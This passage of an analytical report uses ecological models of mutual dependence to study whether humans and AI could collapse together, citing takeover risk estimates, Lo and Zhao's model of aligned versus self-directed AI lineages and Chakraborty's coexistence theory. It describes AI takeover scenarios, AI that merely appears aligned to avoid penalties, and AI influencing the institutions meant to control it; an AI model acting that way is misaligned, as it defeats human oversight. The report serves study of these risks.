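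This is a good reason to doubt that the path would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and offers no way to predict when a social singularity would occur. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-run surveillance and security forces could prevent revolt. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. If people's leverage comes from being needed, resistance has to succeed while institutions still need them. Jedlička's mechanism could act that early, because it only requires people to expect a loss.

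### A sudden takeover or slow adoption

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, sees a high risk of a much faster end. In a Toronto lecture that November, which Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, he warned of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an individual facing the US military.

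Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, which is an estimate of AI's capability rather than of the chance of a takeover (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had already warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" when he joined OpenAI's board (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

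A takeover of this kind could happen while institutions still need people and the systems still rely on human help, because it requires only that people can no longer stop the systems. The probabilities are one expert's judgement, and his emphasis has changed. Kulveit and colleagues cite his 2019 essay as arguing that sudden disempowerment was unlikely, although the slow catastrophe it described could also end in sudden breakdowns.

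Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence.

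If they are right, people have more time to respond, which reduces the danger of rate-induced tipping. However, slow change does not remove an existing threshold, as the obligate pair shows.

### Humans and AI as two populations

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model humans and AI as populations that affect each other's growth. Each member of the AI population is an "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that inherit the same policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and a human generation spans 25 to 120 of these cycles.

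Each instance is either aligned, spending a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, or self-directed, spending everything on making more copies. The proportion of aligned instances in a lineage is its aligned share, f. Lineages that copy themselves faster become more common, whether or not they intend to.

Helping humans slows copying, so alignment needs some compensating advantage. In this model the advantage comes from repair. In each AI generation there is a probability p of a shock that hits a whole lineage at once, such as a failure of shared hardware. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The lineage can also repair itself, and u is its own repair capacity divided by that of humans. If humans offer only repair and s is above one half, selection favours the aligned share

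f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + u)/(2s − 1),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts the protection a lineage gets without paying for it, either because humans restore self-directed instances by mistake or because it can repair itself. As AI becomes more self-sufficient, u rises and f* falls in a straight line.

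Humans grow at the rate

g + Λ(fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋)

per generation. Here g is their growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity and β₋ the harm of self-directed activity. The exposure Λ increases with the number of AI instances per person, up to a maximum Λ_max. At maximum exposure, human growth is zero when the aligned share equals

f_req = (β₋ − g/Λ_max)/(β₊ + β₋).

Lo and Zhao prove that if AI can grow faster than humans without any human repair, the outcome depends on whether f* exceeds f_req. If it does, both populations grow without limit. If f* is below f_req, AI becomes ever more abundant relative to humans, and human numbers fall to zero.

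The next table uses illustrative values: p = 0.05, c = 0.1, s = 1, g = 0.2, β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 and Λ_max = 1. The required share f_req is then 30 percent.

| AI self-repair relative to human repair, u | Aligned share f* | Eventual change in human numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40.5% | +11% |
| 0.20 | 31.0% | +1% |
| 0.22 | 29.1% | −1% |
| 0.30 | 21.5% | −8% |
| 0.50 | 2.5% | −24% |
| 0.60 | 0 | −26% |

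The final outcome switches from growth to extinction at u = 0.21, but the decline just above that value is slow. At u = 0.22, the human population takes about 77 generations to halve. The obligate pair, by contrast, collapses at its threshold.

### Where this model does jump

The aligned share falls gradually when self-repair uses none of a lineage's resources. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages that must divert resources from copying to self-repair. As long as alignment gives more protection per unit of resources, selection favours lineages that put nothing into self-repair. Once self-repair gives even slightly more, the favoured aligned share drops straight to zero, from 50 percent with the table's values.

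This is a jump in what selection favours, but the population changes slowly. Suppose self-repair becomes 10 percent better value than alignment, and a self-reliant lineage starts out 1 percent as common as an aligned one. Its abundance relative to the aligned lineage grows only during shocks, by a tenth each time, so it needs 49 shocks to become as common. That takes about 980 AI generations on average, or about 20 human generations if each spans 50 AI generations.

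A true survival threshold appears when larger human populations can provide more repair. More humans then make alignment more valuable to AI lineages, and more alignment helps the human population grow. This loop also works in reverse. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of this case, the required share is 32 percent. By their equations, AI reaches that share once the human population passes about 2.9 of the simulation's units, after which human growth is assured.

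Whether humans reach the safe level in time can depend on luck. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back, and humans reached the safe level by the fourth generation. Another run had the same starting point but only one early shock, and AI grew too quickly and humans declined towards zero. Humans reached the safe level within ten generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs. The loop resembles the one in the obligate pair, but here only humans die out, because AI can repair itself.

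If AI cannot repair itself at all, and humans do less repair as their numbers fall, AI cannot drive humans extinct. With fewer repairs, shocks shrink the AI population, which then does less harm to humans. In the simulation of this case, AI collapsed, humans recovered, and AI then grew again. Dependence therefore protects humans from extinction even when it produces too little alignment for them to prosper.

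A second threshold arises on the human side. Someone has to check which AI systems deserve repair, and checking lowers that person's growth rate. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who don't check do better, and checking disappears. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many people already check. One example uses the table's values with no AI self-repair and constant maximum exposure, and assumes that checking lowers a person's growth rate by 0.02 but that a fifth of the benefit from aligned AI is reserved for those who check. In the model, checking then spreads to everyone if more than 61 percent of people already do it. Below that share, it dies out, along with the alignment it supported.

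### Control and human self-reliance

Humans can also act directly, by refusing to deploy or fund systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao find that this favours real compliance only if penalties are neither too weak nor too strong. In their example, self-directed behaviour has the advantage if the penalty removes less than about 12 percent of an instance's copies. Above about 56 percent, looking aligned is more advantageous than being aligned, because humans sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. If control ends and people restore all systems alike, the alignment it produced declines. If alignment puts instances at a 5 percent disadvantage in each AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 percent of its former value within one human generation.

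Lo and Zhao compare a model in one appendix with gradual disempowerment. In this model, humans choose how far to rely on AI. The share of human activity that stays independent of AI settles at the chance of a major AI failure per human generation, divided by the fraction of growth lost through independence. As AI becomes more reliable, this share shrinks, and the penalties humans can impose weaken. In one example, independence reduces growth by 30 percent, and at least 40 percent of activity must stay independent for compliance to be worthwhile, so the chance of a major failure must exceed 12 percent per human generation. Independence can therefore decline smoothly past the point where control stops working.

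Lo and Zhao tested how often AI would be aligned enough by drawing 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose, assuming that AI could not repair itself. The aligned share exceeded f_req in 2.4 percent of the combinations, or 36 percent when humans also rewarded good behaviour in normal times. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody has measured the parameters. They also depend on the chosen ranges, since relaxing four of the ranges together raised the 2.4 percent figure to 99.7 percent.

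The model is a limited guide to dependence because its main equations always let humans grow without AI. In this report's terms, humans are therefore facultative partners, never obligate ones. They die out because self-directed AI harms them, whereas the obligate pair dies out because a benefit shrinks. A second limit is that the model works on evolutionary time. In three examples that Lo and Zhao simulated, populations took a median of 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to approach the favoured aligned share after control ended. They leave out AI systems that plan strategically, so their results do not bear on Christiano's forecast of a takeover within three years.

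### A model that assumes its stability

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, describes a relationship he calls conditional mutualism under governance: humans and AI both gain, provided that institutions keep the relationship reciprocal and reversible. Each human and each AI agent has one variable for physical viability, one for trust and one for social legitimacy. AI agents also have one for their freedom to develop. With all the variables in a list x, they change according to

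dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³,

where the cube applies to each variable separately. The term b is support from outside the relationship, and ν limits runaway growth. The matrix A combines the other influences. With their weights included, it is A = Q + G + K − M, where Q is self-limitation, G governance, K conflict and M mutual benefit.

Chakraborty proves that if A is positive definite, the system has only one equilibrium and always reaches it. A is positive definite when self-limitation, governance and conflict together outweigh mutual benefit by enough. This condition excludes tipping points from the start, because a single equilibrium of this kind moves smoothly as conditions change. The theorem that governance makes stability easier to achieve also follows from the model's definition of governance as a term added to A. Conflict has the same sign, so by the same argument more conflict would make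 the system more stable.

A small case shows what the condition rules out. Take one human variable x and one AI variable y, with equal self-limitation and mutual benefit m:

dx/dt = b − x + my − x³,

and the same equation for y with x and y swapped. The condition holds only when m is below 1. If b is 0.2, the shared level falls smoothly, from 1.46 at m = 3 to 1.09 at m = 2 and 0.19 at m = 0. If b is −0.2, so that neither partner has support of its own, the level falls from 1.36 at m = 3 to 0.88 at m = 2. At about m = 1.65 it drops abruptly from 0.46 to −0.93 (the model allows negative values). This is the same contrast as between the facultative and the obligate pair. Chakraborty's theorem that more reciprocity always helps assumes that b is never negative, which leaves out the partners most likely to collapse.

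Chakraborty's simulations use four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI and 7 percent to a state with little benefit for either side. High initial AI development was the main cause of domination. These results do not follow from the stability theorem, and some fall outside its scope because the condition for a single equilibrium cannot hold when there are several possible end states.

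An index of coexistence is high when humans, AI and governance all do well and conflict is low. It was 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none, and 0.352 with too much, which suppressed AI development. The index was most sensitive to how much humans gain from AI (an importance of 0.241), followed by how much AI gains from humans (0.227) and conflict caused by inequality between them (0.215).

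Chakraborty varied one parameter at a time and found a sharp transition when he changed the benefit to humans. At very low values the system tended towards domination, and slightly higher values gave strong coexistence. This is the closest the model comes to an abrupt end caused by declining benefit, but Chakraborty does not report lowering the benefit slowly and then raising it again, so it is unclear whether the system shows hysteresis. Increasing the benefit to AI helped only up to a point, after which domination increased. He describes the numbers as tests of a stylised model, not measurements of any society.

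### Dependence that deepens

All these accounts concern what happens when dependence weakens or control fails. In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised the opposite possibility, that humans and AI could merge into a single evolutionary individual, with natural selection acting on the combination. Mitochondria came from such a merger. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and neither they nor our cells could now survive apart. A similar merger between humans and AI would make both partners obligate, so they would have less reason to abandon or exploit each other, but anything that destroyed one would also destroy the other.

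## Whether humans and AI meet the conditions for abrupt collapse

Humans and AI have not merged in the way that Rainey and Hochberg imagine. At present AI could not last long without people, who could live without it. In the ecological models, abrupt collapse becomes possible when partners depend on each other and cannot live alone. It becomes more likely, or eliminates more species, when a species has several needs at once, many species share the same supporters, and lost partners are hard to replace. Ecologists worked out these conditions for plants and animals, so applying them to humans and AI is inference. Only the figures on how people and AI work today come from observation.

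### What AI still needs from people

AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 90 percent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on the company's filing for a stock market listing. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 percent early in the year. AI took part in more than 90 percent of the research, but none of the work Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

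In a typical coding session, people still make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports this from an analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. This division may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

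Outsiders cannot easily check how far this has gone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

These figures show how much AI contributes to its own improvement, not what it needs to survive. If every researcher at Anthropic resigned tomorrow, the existing models would keep working as long as someone kept the data centres running. Data centres need chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, and people still run the factories, power stations and maintenance crews that provide them. The Decoder reports that even in Anthropic's scenario of AI that fully improves itself, computing power would limit the pace of improvement.

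Robots may eventually take over the physical work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable of its kind. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, but *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the trial's length or number of attempts.

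Repairing a power station is much harder than sorting brackets. If a repair took 20 steps and any mistake spoiled the job, a robot that completed each step with the same 96 percent reliability would finish only 44 percent of repairs without help.

AI also depends on people for money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate, although revenue had grown by 45 percent in three months. Anthropic will struggle to meet them unless customers keep finding its models worth paying for. If AI became less useful to people, AI companies could afford fewer chips and less electricity, and their models would become less useful still, in the same kind of loop that makes the obligate pair collapse.

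For now, AI is an obligate partner of humans. Without people, its abundance would fall as hardware failed and power supplies stopped, though nobody knows how quickly.

### What people need from AI

People ran hospitals, schools and power grids without today's AI systems only a few years ago, so humanity as a whole is a facultative partner. A particular service may be closer to obligate. The test is whether it could continue if its AI systems failed for a month, which would require enough trained staff and the equipment and procedures they need. An organisation that has replaced its staff could fail this test even if the people it dismissed still know how to do the work.

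It is harder to tell whether people are losing the skills themselves. An economic study by Anthropic estimates how jobs would change without the tasks Claude already performs. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticketing and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. These estimates describe the tasks in a job, not the worker's abilities, and a travel agent who no longer plans trips may still know how.

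Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their work. But these opinions do not measure ability. A direct test would compare how well people perform a task without AI before and after a period of working with it.

In the coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the person giving it knew more about the subject, so people still have a reason to keep their skills. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to learn to weaken before AI can do the work. Once people expect AI to take over a task, companies and individuals have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more necessary. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. They argue from incentives and do not measure how much training has already declined.

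### How lost skills could make humans obligate

The two-species model can show how a loss of skills would change the partnership if one species stands for AI and the other for humans. Human "abundance" then means, loosely, how much human activity people's skills and the partnership can sustain together. Skilled people have a positive growth rate without AI. This rate falls as they lose their skills, and once it is negative they become obligate partners.

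The table shows what happens as the mutualistic strength γ declines, with h = 0.1 as before. From top to bottom, humans first lose the ability to live alone, and then AI gains it.

| Humans' growth rate alone | AI's growth rate alone | Outcome as γ falls |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | −0.3 | AI declines gradually to zero at γ = 1.03; humans survive |
| +0.1 | −0.3 | Abrupt collapse at γ = 1.24; AI disappears and humans fall from about 1.0 to 0.1 |
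| −0.3 | −0.3 | Abrupt collapse at γ = 1.463; both disappear |
| −0.3 | +0.1 | Abrupt collapse at γ = 1.24; humans disappear and AI falls from about 1.0 to 0.1 |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | Humans decline gradually to zero at γ = 1.03; AI survives |

Humans and AI are probably near the top of this table today. Whether they would pass through the middle rows depends on whether people lose their skills before AI becomes self-sufficient. If they do, both partners are obligate for a time, and an abrupt collapse can destroy both. If AI becomes self-sufficient first, both partners are facultative for a time, and in this model such a pair has no tipping point.

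A loss of human skills can also cause a collapse by itself. Suppose γ stays at 1.35 and AI's growth rate without humans stays at −0.3. As lost skills lower the human growth rate without AI from +0.3 to zero, human abundance declines from 2.76 to 1.91. When that rate reaches about −0.09, both partners collapse, humans from an abundance of about 1.25 and AI from about 1.15. Relearning the skills does not immediately reverse the collapse. A few remaining people can recover once their growth rate is above zero, but AI can return from small numbers only when the human growth rate exceeds 0.23.

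### Several needs at once

AI needs several inputs together, so a data centre with plenty of chips but no electricity cannot run. In Clegg and Gross's seasonal model, abrupt collapse is possible when pollinators need food in two separate periods, because a sparse community rarely provides food in both. An AI industry that ran short of several inputs at once might fail abruptly for a similar reason. Spare parts and backup generators would soften the effect, as stored honey does for a bee colony.

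This also means that AI could stay obligate until people do almost nothing in its supply chain. If machines did 95 percent of the upkeep, the people who did the other 5 percent could still bring it to a halt. AI's share of the work could therefore rise steadily for years with little effect on its dependence, which might then end quickly as robots learned the last few tasks. For the same reason, the 26 percent of research that Claude leads is a poor measure of how independent AI has become.

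People seldom depend on AI in this way yet. A doctor who uses AI to write up notes can still write them by hand. The danger would be greater in a service that used different AI systems for several essential steps and had no staff who could do any of those steps.

### Shared supporters and the scope for switching

Humans and AI both rely heavily on shared sources of support. Copies of the same AI model share hardware, so one fault can disable them all, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Many businesses and public services use AI models from the same few companies.

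When a data centre fails, everything that uses it stops, whether or not its users support one another. In the simulations of Lever and colleagues, by contrast, pollinators collapse together because each helps keep a shared plant abundant for the others. Customers of an AI company also support each other to some extent, because each helps pay for the model they all use. If many left, the company would have less to spend on serving the rest.

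Supporters can also become too few for the number that rely on them. Lo and Zhao consider a fixed amount of human repair work shared by a growing number of AI systems. Each system receives less help, so its ability to repair itself matters more. In one of their examples, selection stops favouring AI that helps humans once a system's capacity for self-repair reaches about a fifth of the human help available to it, however accurately people choose which systems to repair. If that capacity starts at 4 percent of the available help, a fivefold increase in the number of AI systems reaches this point, even if the technology does not improve.

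Switching partners can prevent or delay a collapse in plant–pollinator networks. People can switch between competing AI companies, but this helps little if those companies depend on the same chip factories or power grid. People can also return to human labour if enough of them still have the skills. AI companies can change suppliers, but AI as a whole can replace people only with machines that do the same work.

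Switching from people to AI is also easier than switching back. Kulveit and colleagues note that human expertise takes years to build and can't be copied directly, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing resources. A company could replace its staff within months but need years to train new ones. This resembles hysteresis, but companies can still retrain people, slowly, if someone pays for it and enough teachers remain.

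### When only humans depend

Suppose now that AI no longer needs humans at all, while humans have become obligate. AI is then like the partner in the two-species model that stayed at a constant abundance, here A = 5. With a = 0.3 and h = 0.1, human abundance H settles at

H = γA/(1 + hγA) − 0.3.

The next table compares this case with the obligate pair, in which each partner needs the other.

| Mutualistic strength γ | Humans, when only they depend | Obligate pair: abundance of each |
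|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.70 | 4.36 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.062 | 0 | 0 |

When humans depend on AI but not the reverse, the feedback that causes abrupt collapse is absent, but the loss still occurs gradually. At γ = 1.463, where the obligate pair collapses, humans are still at 3.92. People have longer to notice a gradual decline, but AI gains nothing from them and so has no reason of its own to restore the benefit.

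Growth in AI could also hide a decline in γ, the benefit each unit of AI provides to humans. Human abundance depends on γ and A only through their product, so it stays the same if γ halves while AI doubles. It would begin to fall only when AI's growth no longer made up for the falling benefit.

This smooth decline assumes that AI is indifferent to people. If AI also competed with them for land or energy, humans would disappear at a higher γ. For example, if this competition lowered the human growth rate by another 0.5, human abundance would reach zero at γ = 0.174 instead of 0.062, still without a jump.

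### Where the comparison breaks down

Plants and pollinators respond to present conditions, whereas people and companies also act on what they expect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also thinks it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause the most advanced development. Steps like these could interrupt a decline long before it reached a threshold.

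Foresight can also speed up a decline. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, plans its business around AI that improves itself, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build such AI.

People can also intervene in ways that a plant cannot. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents at a time were working on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, and in a month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The ecological models don't include this kind of veto. AI systems may also learn to anticipate what people will do, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable ones might influence the institutions meant to evaluate and control them.

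A company can update every copy of a model on the same day, whereas a trait usually takes many generations to spread through a population of bees. Lo and Zhao's main model lets each copy act independently, but in an appendix they assume that all copies in a family do the same thing in each generation. Under that assumption, selection favours either complete alignment or none, except when the two do equally well.

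The calculations above assume that γ falls slowly, but a company, a government or an AI system could withdraw the benefit in a day. Suppose γ drops from 2 to zero while AI's abundance is 5. The table shows what happens to people who have kept their skills, whose growth rate without AI is +0.3, and to people who have lost them, whose rate is −0.3.

| Time after the benefit stops | Humans with skills | Humans without skills |
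|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.30 | 4.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Eventually | 0.30 | 0 |

While AI is working, the group that kept its skills and the group that lost them differ by only 11 percent, so the loss is hard to see. Both groups fall steeply after AI is withdrawn, although neither has a tipping point, and only the skilled group survives.

Human influence also differs from population size because a law, a contract or a coup can transfer it without anyone dying or leaving. Humans are not a single partner, since the owners of an AI company may gain influence as its former workers lose it. Nobody has measured a, h or γ for humans and AI, so we can't use values such as 1.463 and 0.062 to predict when a real relationship would fail.

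The ecological models therefore omit several possible causes of abrupt collapse. One is the deliberate takeover that Christiano fears. A faulty or malicious update could change the behaviour of every copy of a widely used model. A government could order AI systems to shut down, or a war could destroy the factories that make their chips. Fear of losing influence could also start a conflict before any influence was lost, as Jedlička argues. None of these events requires a tipping point, so people could suddenly lose AI's benefits or their own influence even if the one-sided equation described their dependence correctly.
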